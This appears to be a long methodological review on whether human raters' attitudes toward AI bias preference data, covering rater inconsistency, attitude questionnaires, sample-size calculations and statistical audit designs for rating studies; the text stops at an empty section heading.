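People sometimes give the same answer very different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had rated the same answer to the same message more than once. In 20% of 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items, the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant said "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. A general attitude toward AI is unlikely to explain these three scores, because it would have had to change sharply during a task that took most people little more than an hour. The other answers on the screen may explain part of the difference, since a plain greeting looks better beside three bad replies.

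Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistency affects group verdicts in PluriHarms. For each rater, they compared the variation in harm scores among requests on the same theme with the variation among randomly chosen requests. They treated raters above the median on this measure as inconsistent. They then simulated five-person panels that decided by majority vote whether a request was harmful.

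The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests, but its appendix suggests a lower figure. Panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from the full pool on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Panels of inconsistent raters differed from the full pool on 11 requests. The 18.6% probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28, or 18.7%.

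Some of the raters classified as inconsistent may have been careful. The dataset deliberately includes both mild and serious requests, so a careful rater's scores can vary a lot within a theme. Within the theme of crime, for example, a rater could reasonably score a question about how locks work at 5 for harm and a request for help with a burglary at 95. Raters with more consistent scores judged requests to be about 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only those raters makes a panel stricter without necessarily making it more accurate.

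The result shows that the choice of raters can change a verdict, but not that attitudes toward AI cause the change. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits, including the combined measure that covers AI literacy, barely predicted their inconsistency. They did not measure whether raters liked AI.

People may also fail to object when someone misreports their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. On four trials per person, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why. In 91% of these 200 trials, the explanation didn't mention the swap. For example, one person rejected an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, but praised it as specific and accurate when it was presented as their choice.

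Wu's experiment suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check for the influence of attitudes. People can give a fluent reason for a choice they didn't make, so they may also give one that leaves out what influenced them. The 91% of swaps that went undetected is not an error rate for preference labels, because an ordinary project would already have stored the original click. People may also have noticed more swaps than this figure implies, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person mentioned it in the explanation. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards. Wu's account of the methods includes no measure of attitudes toward AI.

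Random mistakes are a different problem from a shared attitude, but an attitude may more easily change a rater's choice when the rater's preference is weak. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding 0.3 to an answer's score raises its chance of winning from 50% to 57% if the two answers are evenly matched, but only from 95% to 96% if it already leads by 3.

Wu's experiments suggest that errors on close pairs also harm reward models the most. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Attitudes are unlikely to reverse every close choice, so their effect should be much weaker, and it could be hard to notice. When Wu reversed 10% of labels at random, the models' accuracy on separate test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. If raters with the same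 attitudes also labelled the test pairs, accuracy might not fall at all.

### Answers that are about AI itself

Attitudes toward AI seem most likely to affect a rater's choice between two answers when, in one of them, the AI refuses a request, admits that it could be wrong, claims to have feelings or discusses AI's risks. Preference data give some evidence of how raters respond on average to a few of these behaviours.

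Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed 10,000 English conversations from Arena, the public comparison site. They used a language model to label which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared the labels with users' votes. Their measure, strength, runs from -1 to 1 and combines how often the trait separates the two answers with how well the labels match the votes. Users tended to favour answers that made more confident statements (0.10) and to vote against those that admitted more limitations or uncertainty (-0.05) or refused to answer (-0.05).

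Small figures like these can reflect a strong reaction to an uncommon trait. If one answer were more confident in every pair, a strength of 0.10 would mean that the more confident answer won 55% of the time. If one answer refused and the other didn't in only 10% of pairs, a strength of -0.05 would mean that the refusing answer won 25% of those pairs. The figures are also only correlations, so confident answers may win partly because they tend to be right. Findeis and colleagues found that users also favoured more factually correct answers.

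Chen and colleagues found a similar penalty in PRISM. Among answers to the same message, those with one standard deviation more refusal or disclaimer language were rated 2.14 points lower on the 100-point scale, after adjusting for length and other features. Their measure combines phrases that refuse a request with phrases that remind the reader that an AI is speaking, so it can't separate annoyance at not getting an answer from a reaction to the reminder.

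People also differed in how strongly they penalised this language, and the differences persisted across conversations. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the penalty had a standard deviation between people of 0.12 and an average of roughly 0.09, if the average converts in the same way as the effect of length. Some people may therefore not mind such language, or may even like it. An interaction between attitudes and this language feature would produce this pattern, but so would differences in patience or in views about safety. Chen and colleagues had no attitude measure that could distinguish these explanations.

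How attitudes would affect such ratings is largely conjecture, and even the direction is uncertain. A sceptic might reward an answer that includes "I may be wrong" because she thinks machines should admit their limits, or mark it down as further proof that the machine is useless. An enthusiast could see a refusal as responsible, or as an unnecessary restriction on a model that could easily have helped. A rater's beliefs about how often the model is wrong might matter more here than her attitude.

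Claims of feeling could divide raters more predictably. If a chatbot replies to news of a bereavement with "my heart aches for you", an enthusiast may find it warm and a sceptic may find it dishonest. The nearest evidence comes from studies of labelled content. Rubin and colleagues found that an AI label hurt replies most when they claimed to share someone's feelings. In preference data, though, both replies come from an AI, and the rater can prefer the one that offers sympathy without claiming to have feelings.

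Statements about AI's risks are probably the best place to look for an effect of attitude, because a rater's attitude toward AI is close to being an opinion on those risks. One answer might say that advanced AI could kill everyone, and another that such fears are overblown. In Eder and colleagues' study, people favoured answers that matched their opinions on subjects other than AI. If raters do the same with their opinions about AI, ratings from a mostly enthusiastic pool would train a model to sound more reassuring about AI.

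Most conversations aren't about AI, so even a strong effect of raters' attitudes toward AI might barely change a model's overall ranking while noticeably changing how it talks about itself. PRISM contains a cluster of conversations about AI and machine learning, where researchers could look for the effect if they knew how the participants felt about AI.

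## Measuring raters' attitudes

A questionnaire of four to twenty questions can measure raters' attitudes toward AI, and most people can finish it in a few minutes. But the scores may be too noisy to detect a modest effect of attitudes on ratings, the rating work may itself change the scores, and raters who think their jobs depend on their answers may not answer truthfully.

### Four questionnaires

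The oldest of the four main scales is the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS). It has 12 statements about AI's attractions ("Artificial Intelligence is exciting") and eight about its drawbacks ("I find Artificial Intelligence sinister"), with a separate score for each set. *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022) confirmed that the statements fall into these two groups. Schepman and Rodway have since cut the scale to ten statements and checked the short version on a representative British sample (*Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, 2026).

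*Attitudes Towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) introduced ATTARI-12, a 12-statement questionnaire that covers what people think about AI, how they feel about it and what they would do with it. Half of the statements are favourable and half unfavourable, and together they give one score. The questionnaire opens with a short explanation of AI so that respondents don't have different things in mind, such as a humanoid robot or a spam filter.

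AIAS-4 is the shortest scale. In *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, Grassini (2023) asks people whether AI will improve their life, whether it will improve their work, whether they will use it, and whether it is good for humanity.

The newest scale has six statements and produces one score. Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence*, designed it for large surveys and tested it on far more people than the other scales were tested on. They found no meaningful differential item functioning, which occurs when people from different groups respond differently to a statement despite having the same overall attitude.

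| Scale | Questions | Scores | Reliability and fit | Main validation samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS | 20 | 2 | Alpha 0.88 (positive), 0.82 (negative) | 304 UK crowdworkers |
| ATTARI-12 | 12 | 1 | Alpha 0.93; 0.80 on retest after a month | 490 US crowdworkers, 150 German students |
| AIAS-4 | 4 | 1 | Alpha 0.90 | 230 UK and 300 US crowdworkers |
| Novotny and colleagues | 6 | 1 | Excellent fit to a single dimension | 1,001 people in Germany, 3,091 in the US |

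Cronbach's alpha measures how closely a person's answers to a scale's different questions agree, with a maximum of 1. Asking nearly the same question several times can raise alpha, so AIAS-4's 0.90 doesn't mean that it covers as many aspects of people's attitudes as a longer scale.

Some GAAIS statements are about AI's capabilities, such as "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors". Dana, the former translator, could have good evidence for agreeing with that and still like AI. The statement was only weakly related to the rest of the negative set (a loading of 0.31, compared with 0.85 for the "sinister" statement). Schepman and Rodway kept it because they regard confidence in AI's performance as part of an attitude toward it. An auditor who wants to separate dislike from mistaken beliefs should analyse answers to it separately.

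The six-question scale seems the best choice for most audits that need one score. Beck and colleagues used it in the emissions experiment, so there is some evidence that it predicts how people check AI output.

### One score or two

A person can be both excited by AI and frightened of it. If a scale averages all her responses, she gets the same middling score as someone who has never thought about AI. The two might still rate an answer about AI's dangers quite differently, since the subject could matter much more to her. Schepman and Rodway found a correlation of only 0.40 between the positive and negative subscales of the GAAIS, and two dimensions fitted responses to the scale much better than one.

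Stein and colleagues object that acceptance and fear are opposite ends of one spectrum. Part of the apparent split between them may come from how the statements are worded. A rater in a hurry who ticks "agree" for every statement on the GAAIS would score 4 out of 5 on the positive side and 2 on the negative side, where low scores mean more worry, so she would look ambivalent. On ATTARI-12 she would score a neutral 3, because the favourable and unfavourable statements cancel out. On AIAS-4 she would look enthusiastic, because all four statements are favourable.

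In ATTARI-12, negative wording accounted for 21% of the variation the questions shared, and general attitude for the other 79%. By a rough calculation, a wording effect of that size would leave the favourable and unfavourable halves correlated at about 0.75. The GAAIS correlation of 0.40 is well below that, so some of the ambivalence is probably real.

AIAS-4 avoids the problem because it doesn't measure fear of AI. Its first version included a statement that AI is a threat to humans, but answers to it correlated only weakly with answers to the other statements (0.15 to 0.34). Grassini dropped it, which raised Cronbach's alpha from 0.83 to 0.90. The shorter scale can't distinguish someone who is wholly enthusiastic about AI from someone who expects to use it and benefit from it but eventually regret it.

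One attitude score is enough if the auditor wants to know whether people who like AI rate it more generously. Two are useful when the outputs discuss AI's risks, or when many raters have reason to fear AI. But two scores require two tests, which makes a false alarm more likely, so it is better to choose the number of scores before looking at the ratings.

### Asking about a particular system

None of these scales would show that Dana wrongly believes the system can't keep its terminology consistent. To find that out, someone has to ask her about the system itself, preferably with a question that has a checkable answer, such as "In how many of 100 long documents would this system use inconsistent terms?" The auditor can then compare her estimate with the system's record.

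Raters' expectations of a product may matter more than their feelings about AI when they are all rating the same product. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that people's evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Participants answered matching questions before and after using a chatbot, such as whether they expected it to increase their productivity and whether it had. A scale of general attitudes toward AI makes more sense when the same raters will judge many systems, or won't know which system they are judging. *Developing and Validating the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* (Liebherr, Almourad and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure that is broader than expectations of one product but narrower than attitudes toward AI in general.

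General and specific views of AI can move in opposite directions. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) surveyed 12 people before and after they took part. On 5-point scales, their average general attitude toward AI rose from 3.23 to 3.59, while their trust in chatbots' advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92. With 12 people this could easily be chance, but a project that asked only one of the questions would have missed the other change.

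### When to ask

Asking about attitudes just before the rating starts is convenient, but it makes raters think about AI. A rater who has just agreed that AI is sinister may read the next answer more suspiciously, or feel that she should rate it consistently with that view. Political scientists similarly disagree about where to put questions that measure prejudice. As d'Urso, Bonilla and Bogdanowicz (2025) explain in *Where to place sensitive questions*, some researchers want these questions first so that the experiment can't affect the answers, while others want them last so that the questions can't affect the experiment.

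Asking raters about their attitudes before they rate may distort their ratings only modestly. Albertson and Jessee (2022) randomly placed questions about racial resentment before or after a classic experiment comparing support for "welfare" with support for "assistance to the poor", and found little evidence that the order changed the result. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare in random order. The estimated effect of a safety objective on their choices was about the same wherever a topic came, but the estimated effect of a government option shifted by 0.03 to 0.04 in later topics. Neither study had people rate AI outputs.

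Asking raters about their attitudes after they rate seems riskier, because experience with an AI can change opinions of it quickly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 529 people shared an emotional experience with an AI. Their ratings of the emotional support it provides were 1.07 points higher after the conversation than before, a large change (d = 0.91). A general attitude is probably harder to change than an opinion of one conversation partner, but even a small change can mislead an auditor. Suppose attitudes have no effect on ratings, and raters happen to receive batches of different quality. Those with good batches give high scores and finish the day liking AI a little more. The auditor then finds that people who like AI rate it higher, and wrongly concludes that their attitudes raised their ratings.

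Asking about attitudes days before the task avoids both problems, but some people don't return. In the emissions experiment, which left a one-week gap, only 39% did. Beck and colleagues paid £0.75 per survey, so each attitude score they could match to a rater cost about £1.94, almost exactly what they paid for the task itself. At that return rate, a project that needs 434 raters with known attitudes would have to survey about 1,125 people.

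People are more likely to return for a second survey when they have a reason to. Of 166 German students who filled in ATTARI-12 for course credit, 150 did so again about a month later, and their two scores correlated at 0.80. An attitude score is therefore still useful after a month, so a company with a stable workforce could measure raters' attitudes when they sign up. Since the project has scores for everyone it surveyed, it can also check whether the people who dropped out were more sceptical of AI than those who stayed.

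If there is no time to ask in advance, the project team can randomly assign half the raters to answer the attitude questions before the task and half after it. A difference in ratings between the halves would suggest that the questions influenced how raters did the task, and a difference in attitude scores would suggest that doing the task influenced their answers.

### What a noisy score costs

A questionnaire never captures an attitude perfectly. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and the rest is noise: a misread question, a bad mood, a slip of the mouse. Noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

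observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the true correlation between raters' attitudes and their average ratings is 0.15, a scale with reliability 0.80 will show about 0.134, and one with reliability 0.50 about 0.106. Smaller correlations take more raters to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the number of raters is roughly

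n = (2.80 / atanh(r))² + 3

The 2.80 is 1.96, from the 5% level, plus 0.84, from the 80% chance. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh, barely changes small correlations but makes their sampling error easy to calculate.

| Reliability of the attitude score | Correlation the project would see | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (perfect) | 0.150 | 347 |
| 0.93 | 0.145 | 373 |
| 0.80 | 0.134 | 434 |
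| 0.50 | 0.106 | 695 |

The last row is realistic for a single question. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of one typical question from the alpha of the whole scale. For ATTARI-12 this is 0.93 / (12 - 11 × 0.93), or about 0.53. Asking one question instead of all 12 would save each rater a minute or two, but it could mean recruiting over 250 more raters.

The assumed true correlation of 0.15 is close to the estimate from the emissions experiment. There, the difference in missed errors between people in the two halves of the attitude scale was a little over four times its standard error. With 1,230 people, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.12. Splitting the scale in half loses some information, so the full scores would probably have given a correlation nearer 0.15.

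A project with 40 raters is unlikely to detect an effect of this size. It has an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation only if that correlation is at least about 0.43. If the true correlation is 0.15 and the scale's reliability is 0.80, the chance of a significant result is about 13%. A nonsignificant result with 40 raters is therefore almost no evidence that attitudes don't matter.

### Why more ratings don't replace more raters

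A study with 40 raters has only 40 attitudes to compare, even if those raters produced 40,000 ratings. If the five raters most enthusiastic about AI also happen to be generous scorers, their generosity will affect all of the thousand or so ratings each of them gives. More ratings from the same people would measure this coincidence more precisely, but wouldn't show whether enthusiasm raises scores.

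Extra ratings do help up to a point, because they give a better estimate of how generous each rater is. The figures above assume that the project knows this exactly. Suppose instead that raters' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and that single ratings vary around each rater's own average with a standard deviation of 0.8. The attitude scale again has a reliability of 0.80, and the true correlation is 0.15:

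| Ratings per rater | Raters needed | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 870 | 3,480 |
| 16 | 543 | 8,688 |
| 100 | 451 | 45,100 |
| 1,000 | 436 | 436,000 |

The number of raters needed never falls below 434, however many ratings each person gives. Going from 100 ratings each to 1,000 reduces the number of raters by only 15 but requires about 390,000 more ratings. If recruiting people is cheap, the design in the first row is the best value.

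### Are raters like the public?

A pool's average attitude matters as well as its spread. Stein and colleagues found that 298 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, averaged 3.60 on ATTARI-12, where 3 is neutral. Given the standard deviation of 0.81, roughly three quarters of them probably scored above neutral, towards the favourable end. That is close to the 80/20 pool in the earlier invented example, although the public's average attitude may differ from the questionnaire's neutral point.

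Other crowdworkers were less positive about AI. The British GAAIS sample, surveyed in 2021, averaged 3.60 on the positive subscale but only 3.10 on the negative one. On AIAS-4, a 1-to-10 scale, British participants averaged 5.5, the midpoint, and Americans about 6.2. Grassini warns that people who do research tasks online may be more comfortable with technology than the general population.

Matching a pool to the public on age and sex won't necessarily fix this, because the matched pool could still contain too many AI enthusiasts. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, age and gender explained just 2% of the variation in attitudes. Adding eight personality traits and a measure of belief in conspiracies raised the total to only 14%.

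Public surveys from 2026 don't settle how far crowdworkers' attitudes toward AI differ from the general public's. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which covers nine countries, scores views of AI's benefits and risks separately, so its results can't be compared directly with a single ATTARI-12 score. It does show that similar questions can be less reliable in some countries than in others. The alpha of its benefits scale was 0.88 in the UK and the US but 0.71 in China. To detect a true correlation of 0.15, a project would need about 394 raters with an alpha of 0.88 and 489 with an alpha of 0.71. If attitudes seem to matter less among Chinese raters, the questionnaire's lower reliability may be the reason.

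A direct comparison would involve asking raters and a sample of the public the same questions in the same month. With 300 raters, 500 members of the public and a standard deviation of 0.81, the difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 0.12 points. With published national averages, the project would not need to survey the public itself. LMU Munich's *Measuring attitudes towards AI* announced plans to give an adapted version of the six-question scale to a representative Dutch panel in late 2025.

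These studies used crowdworkers, but contracted professionals produce most of the preference data for the best-known models. Those professionals may have sought the work because AI fascinates them, or taken it, like Dana, because AI had ruined their previous job. Their attitudes toward AI could be more or less favourable than crowdworkers'.

### Raters who fear for their jobs

One GAAIS statement reads, "People like me will suffer if Artificial Intelligence is used more and more." A crowdworker can respond to it freely in a university survey, but a contractor asked by an AI company may be less candid if she wonders who will see her answer and whether sceptics get fewer tasks.

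Stein and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between people's attitude scores and their general tendency to give answers that make them look good. This is reassuring about university surveys, but the participants in this study had nothing to lose by saying they disliked AI.

Strategic answers distort an audit in two ways. Suppose a pool has 50 enthusiasts and 50 sceptics, and 20 of the sceptics pretend to be enthusiasts. The pool now appears to have 70 enthusiasts and 30 sceptics, so the auditor will think it leans toward AI when it is balanced. The measured gap in ratings between the groups also shrinks to five sevenths of its true size, because 20 of the 70 apparent enthusiasts are sceptics. Raters might instead fake scepticism if they heard that the company preferred sceptics for error checking. The risk of faking is reason enough for a company not to use the scores to hire,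 pay or assign people.

The survey can be confidential but not fully anonymous, because someone has to match raters' attitudes to their ratings. The project should explain the difference to raters. An outside researcher can collect the answers under random codes and destroy the list that links codes to names when the analysis is done. The researcher can also give the company results only for large groups, since in a team of 40, a table of attitudes by language and age could identify the one Finnish speaker over 60. Raters should also be free to skip questions, as Schepman and Rodway allowed with a "prefer not to answer" option. Fewer than 1% of answers in their study were missing, though nervous raters might use the option more.

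To check whether raters are answering honestly, the project can give a random group of them the same questions through a link that doesn't record their identity. These answers can't be matched with ratings, but if they are clearly less favourable to AI on average than the coded answers, some raters are probably hiding their dislike of AI. With 175 people in each group, the project has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

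## Testing whether attitudes are shifting a set of ratings

Even when a project has its raters' attitude scores, a gap in average ratings between those who like AI and those who don't is weak evidence that attitudes are shifting the ratings. Those who like AI may have rated better outputs, or may be younger or more generous. To rule out such explanations, an auditor has to control who rates what and add some items and instructions that the project wouldn't otherwise use.

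### Building the audit

The auditor should start by having raters with different attitudes judge some of the same items. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that interviews job applicants. One reviewer worked on every batch, and a stricter colleague joined her in May. On the same batches, his scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below hers. The agent was improving by about 0.10 standard deviations a month, but the average score hardly moved because his scores pulled it down. If he had replaced her, nobody could have told whether scores fell because the reviewer was stricter or because the agent had become worse.

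If the auditor assigns shared items at random, a gap between sceptics and enthusiasts can't come from the items. It could still come from differences between the groups other than their attitudes to AI, and it doesn't show which group is right. The main cost is paying for several ratings of each item. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid their raters £9 an hour in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. At that rate a one-minute rating costs 15p, so having 434 raters judge 40 items each costs about £2,600. Their own comparisons involved talking to two chatbots and took about 15 minutes, or £2.25 each.

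Next, the auditor should plant some items with known errors and some known to be correct. When sceptics and enthusiasts disagree, the auditor can use these items to check whether either group is making mistakes, and which one, though not on matters of taste. The correct items are essential because without them a rater who flags everything would look perfect. With 434 raters, ten planted items add about £650 to the cost of the study, plus the time of an expert who writes the answer key without the AI's help.

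If raters will see labels, the auditor should also randomly label some texts as AI-written or human-written and leave others unlabelled, with each rater seeing all three kinds. The human-labelled texts show how much of an AI enthusiast's generosity is unrelated to AI. The unlabelled ones show whether a gap between ratings under the two labels comes from harshness toward AI or leniency toward people. This test takes little extra time, but it deceives raters. The project needs an ethics review, has to tell raters the truth afterwards, and should keep these ratings out of its training data. Randomly showing or hiding a true label avoids the deception but can't test how people would rate the same AI text if they thought a person wrote it. Projects whose raters know that every answer comes from the same model can skip this test.

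Finally, the auditor can give a random half of the raters a short briefing on what the system can do. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* provides a template. Its 162 participants each read a page giving a chatbot's name, release year and ability scores before using it. The page was accurate, too favourable or too unfavourable. Before using the chatbot, people who had read the too favourable page rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the too unfavourable one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still there, even though the description hadn't affected the quality of the work people produced with the chatbot. The effect didn't detectably vary with how often people used chatbots or how comfortable they were with them.

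In an audit, the briefing should be true. Dana, the former translator, might read that the system used inconsistent terms in 4 of 100 long documents. The auditor then asks both halves of the raters to estimate that number, to check whether the briefing changed their beliefs. If sceptics' and enthusiasts' ratings differ less after the briefing, beliefs about the system probably explain part of the gap. If the two groups now agree about the system's record but still rate it differently, a false belief about how consistently it uses terms can't be the reason.

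The briefing costs only about £100 for three minutes of 217 people's time, but recruiting enough raters is expensive. Even if the briefing removed the attitude gap completely, detecting that change would take about four times as many raters as detecting the gap, or roughly 1,700 instead of 434. Most projects can't afford this, so they should use the briefing only if the earlier tests find a gap worth explaining.

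### A model with raters, items and attitudes

A multilevel model can analyse all of these ratings together. It extends the earlier sum for a single rating:

rating = average + item + rater + b × attitude + h × feature + g × attitude × feature + own reaction × feature + noise

"Item" is how far a text scores above or below the average, and "rater" is any leniency that the rater's attitude doesn't explain. The letters b and g mean the same as before, and h is now the effect of a feature, such as an AI label, on a rater of average attitude. "Own reaction" allows raters to respond differently to the feature for reasons unrelated to attitude. Without this term, a few raters with strong, unusual reactions can make the estimate of g look much more certain than it is.

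The model is called multilevel because it treats the item, rater and own-reaction terms as draws from bell curves and estimates each curve's width. This keeps the estimate for a rater with only three ratings close to the average, since three harsh scores might be due to chance.

In pairwise data, the outcome is the log-odds of choosing A over B instead of a rating. The item and feature terms become differences between A and B, and a rater's general leniency drops out because it affects both equally. Raters can still differ in which kind of answer they prefer. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared stories by different language models. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the story pairs, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of the samples. Once they also allowed for differences between annotators, the preference for GPT-5 was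 no longer statistically significant.

For the planted items, the outcome is whether the rater flagged the item, and the feature is whether the item is really wrong. On the scale used to calculate d', h is the d' of a rater with an average attitude, and g is how much d' changes with each one-point increase in attitude.

### Reading the results

Suppose 434 raters each score 40 texts from 1 to 7, with a random half of each person's texts labelled as AI-written and the rest as human-written. Some texts also have a confident tone. Attitude is in standard deviations from the raters' average. These invented results might come back:

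| Term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| b: attitude (human label, plain tone) | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| h: AI label | -0.25 | -0.29 to -0.21 |
| g: attitude × AI label | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| g: attitude × confident tone | 0.02 | -0.02 to 0.06 |
| Standard deviation of raters' leniency | 0.60 | |

The AI label lowers the score by 0.25 points when the rater's attitude toward AI is average, by 0.13 when it is one standard deviation more favourable, and by 0.37 when it is one standard deviation less favourable. Adding b and g gives an attitude effect of 0.22 points per standard deviation, but only 0.12 of that is specific to the AI label.

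Attitudes may still affect the ratings for confident tone, but probably by less than 0.06 points. The last row shows that raters differ much more in ordinary leniency than in anything related to attitude. If different people rate different systems, these differences in leniency could distort the comparison more than attitudes would.

The auditor randomised the labels, so the labels caused the 0.25-point drop. The 0.12 may be due to something else that tends to accompany raters' attitudes, because the attitudes weren't randomised.

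### The many-facet Rasch model

The multilevel model above treats the step from 6 to 7 as the same size as the step from 3 to 4, but raters may be much more reluctant to give a 7. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates the size of each step:

log(P_k / P_(k-1)) = θ - δ - ρ - τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives score k rather than the score just below it. On the right side, θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on a criterion such as accuracy, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching score k from the one below. Suppose the right side equals 1 when a rater of average severity considers giving a summary a 5. The odds of a 5 over a 4 are then about 2.7 to 1. For a rater who is 1 point more severe, the odds are even. Because severity and quality are on the same scale, the summary would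 have to be 1 point better to bring the odds back to 2.7 to 1.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version that also lets step sizes differ between raters, to allow for people who avoid the ends of the scale. In their reanalysis of OpenAI's summaries, two models trained on human feedback moved above all the other models and the human-written summaries. On raw scores, one of the two had ranked behind two other models, probably partly because a severe rater who favoured middling scores had judged its summaries. But the new ranking is less secure because the researchers had to fit the statistical model to each system separately, as they couldn't estimate a version that covered them all. They call their results a proof of concept.

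Correlating the raters' severities with their attitude scores would estimate only b. To estimate g, the auditor has to let severity depend on the feature. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) did this for nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. It fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human raters, then let each model's severity vary with the group a comment targeted. Of the 126 adjustments to severity, 82 were statistically significant. For example, every model labelled comments targeting Muslims as hateful more readily than its general severity predicted.

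An audit of attitudes could use groups of human raters instead of the language models, and labels or tones instead of the targeted groups. If sceptics rated AI-labelled texts 0.3 points more severely than their general severity predicts, their odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores on those texts would be about a quarter lower.

The model's assumptions need checking. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), researchers usually assume that a rater is equally severe with everyone, and even extended versions of the model assume that all raters are equally consistent. In Zhang and Esposito's data, the gap between the two main reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, which is more than chance would explain. The same reviewer was stricter every time, so assuming a constant gap was good enough for studying a trend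 over months but not for judging a single batch.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted the model to human ratings of summaries and, separately, to ratings by language models. An auditor could copy its checks on how far the predicted ratings are from the real ones, whether the estimates are precise enough to tell good summaries from bad ones, and whether raters used every point on the scale.

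### False alarms

An apparent effect of attitude may be an effect of age, expertise or experience with AI. Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the UK and the US compare 28 language models, and found that preferences varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity, the other two characteristics they studied. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If the older raters in a pool also like AI less, the differences in preference that come with age will look like an effect of attitude.

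The auditor needs to include an age-by-feature term alongside the attitude-by-feature term, so that differences in how older and younger raters respond to the feature aren't mistaken for effects of attitude. Adding age by itself only adjusts for older people being harsher or kinder overall. Experience with AI is harder to handle because people who like AI tend to use it more. Adjusting for experience may remove part of a real effect of attitude, so it is best to report the results with and without the adjustment.

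Leaving out the rater terms can also produce false positives, because the analysis then treats one person's fifty ratings as if they came from fifty people. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed a dataset of ratings of offensive comments in which earlier researchers had found differences between groups of raters. When the model included a term for every rater, no characteristic such as age or gender had a clear effect by itself, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that the rater terms may be the reason.

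Group effects sometimes remain, though. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compared models of safety ratings that had only rater and item terms with models that also included demographics. Demographics improved the fit in all but two of the datasets, but on average explained only about 5% of the variation between raters. An auditor can test attitudes the same way, by comparing models with and without attitude scores.

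When raters judge different items, chance differences in who gets which items can look like effects of the raters' own characteristics. In another dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to texts with a lot of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. By coincidence, more Hindu annotators had received such texts, and they tended to rate them as not hateful. The same could happen if a project gave its legal questions to former lawyers who happened to dislike AI.

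Excluding people after they have seen a label can undo the random assignment, as probably happened when Ruben and colleagues dropped participants who couldn't name the stated author. Attention checks should come before the label, and the main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group. This estimates the effect of showing a label, including to people who overlook it, which is usually what researchers want to know.

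Testing many features makes a false alarm likely. If an auditor tests 20 features that have no connection with attitude, the chance that at least one reaches the 5% significance level is about 64%. Zhang and Esposito tested nine aspects of their agent's performance for a trend, and five showed a significant one before any correction. Four trends remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. Only one remained significant after the stricter Holm correction, which limits the chance of any false finding at all.

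Another safeguard is to look for effects in half the raters and test them in the other half. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters in a large dataset, only about half the effects appeared in both groups.

### Effects that cancel out

An audit can also miss real effects when they cancel out. For example, enthusiasts might rate confident answers 0.3 points higher than sceptics do and cautious answers 0.3 points lower. If half of the answers are confident, the two groups will have the same average rating. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the strict reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than his colleague about the agent's delays but only 0.13 harsher about the structure of the conversation, and he reported fewer critical failures than she did. His average score would have hidden these differences. The auditor therefore has to test each feature separately, even though this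 increases the risk of false alarms.

An audit can also have much less evidence than it seems to if its raters work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates this with a formula from survey research. If raters work in groups of n and their answers correlate at ρ within each group, the equivalent number of independent raters is the total divided by 1 + (n - 1)ρ. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is a guess, since nobody has measured this correlation for preference data. Recruiting through several companies would reduce the problem.

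### Fixing predictions in advance

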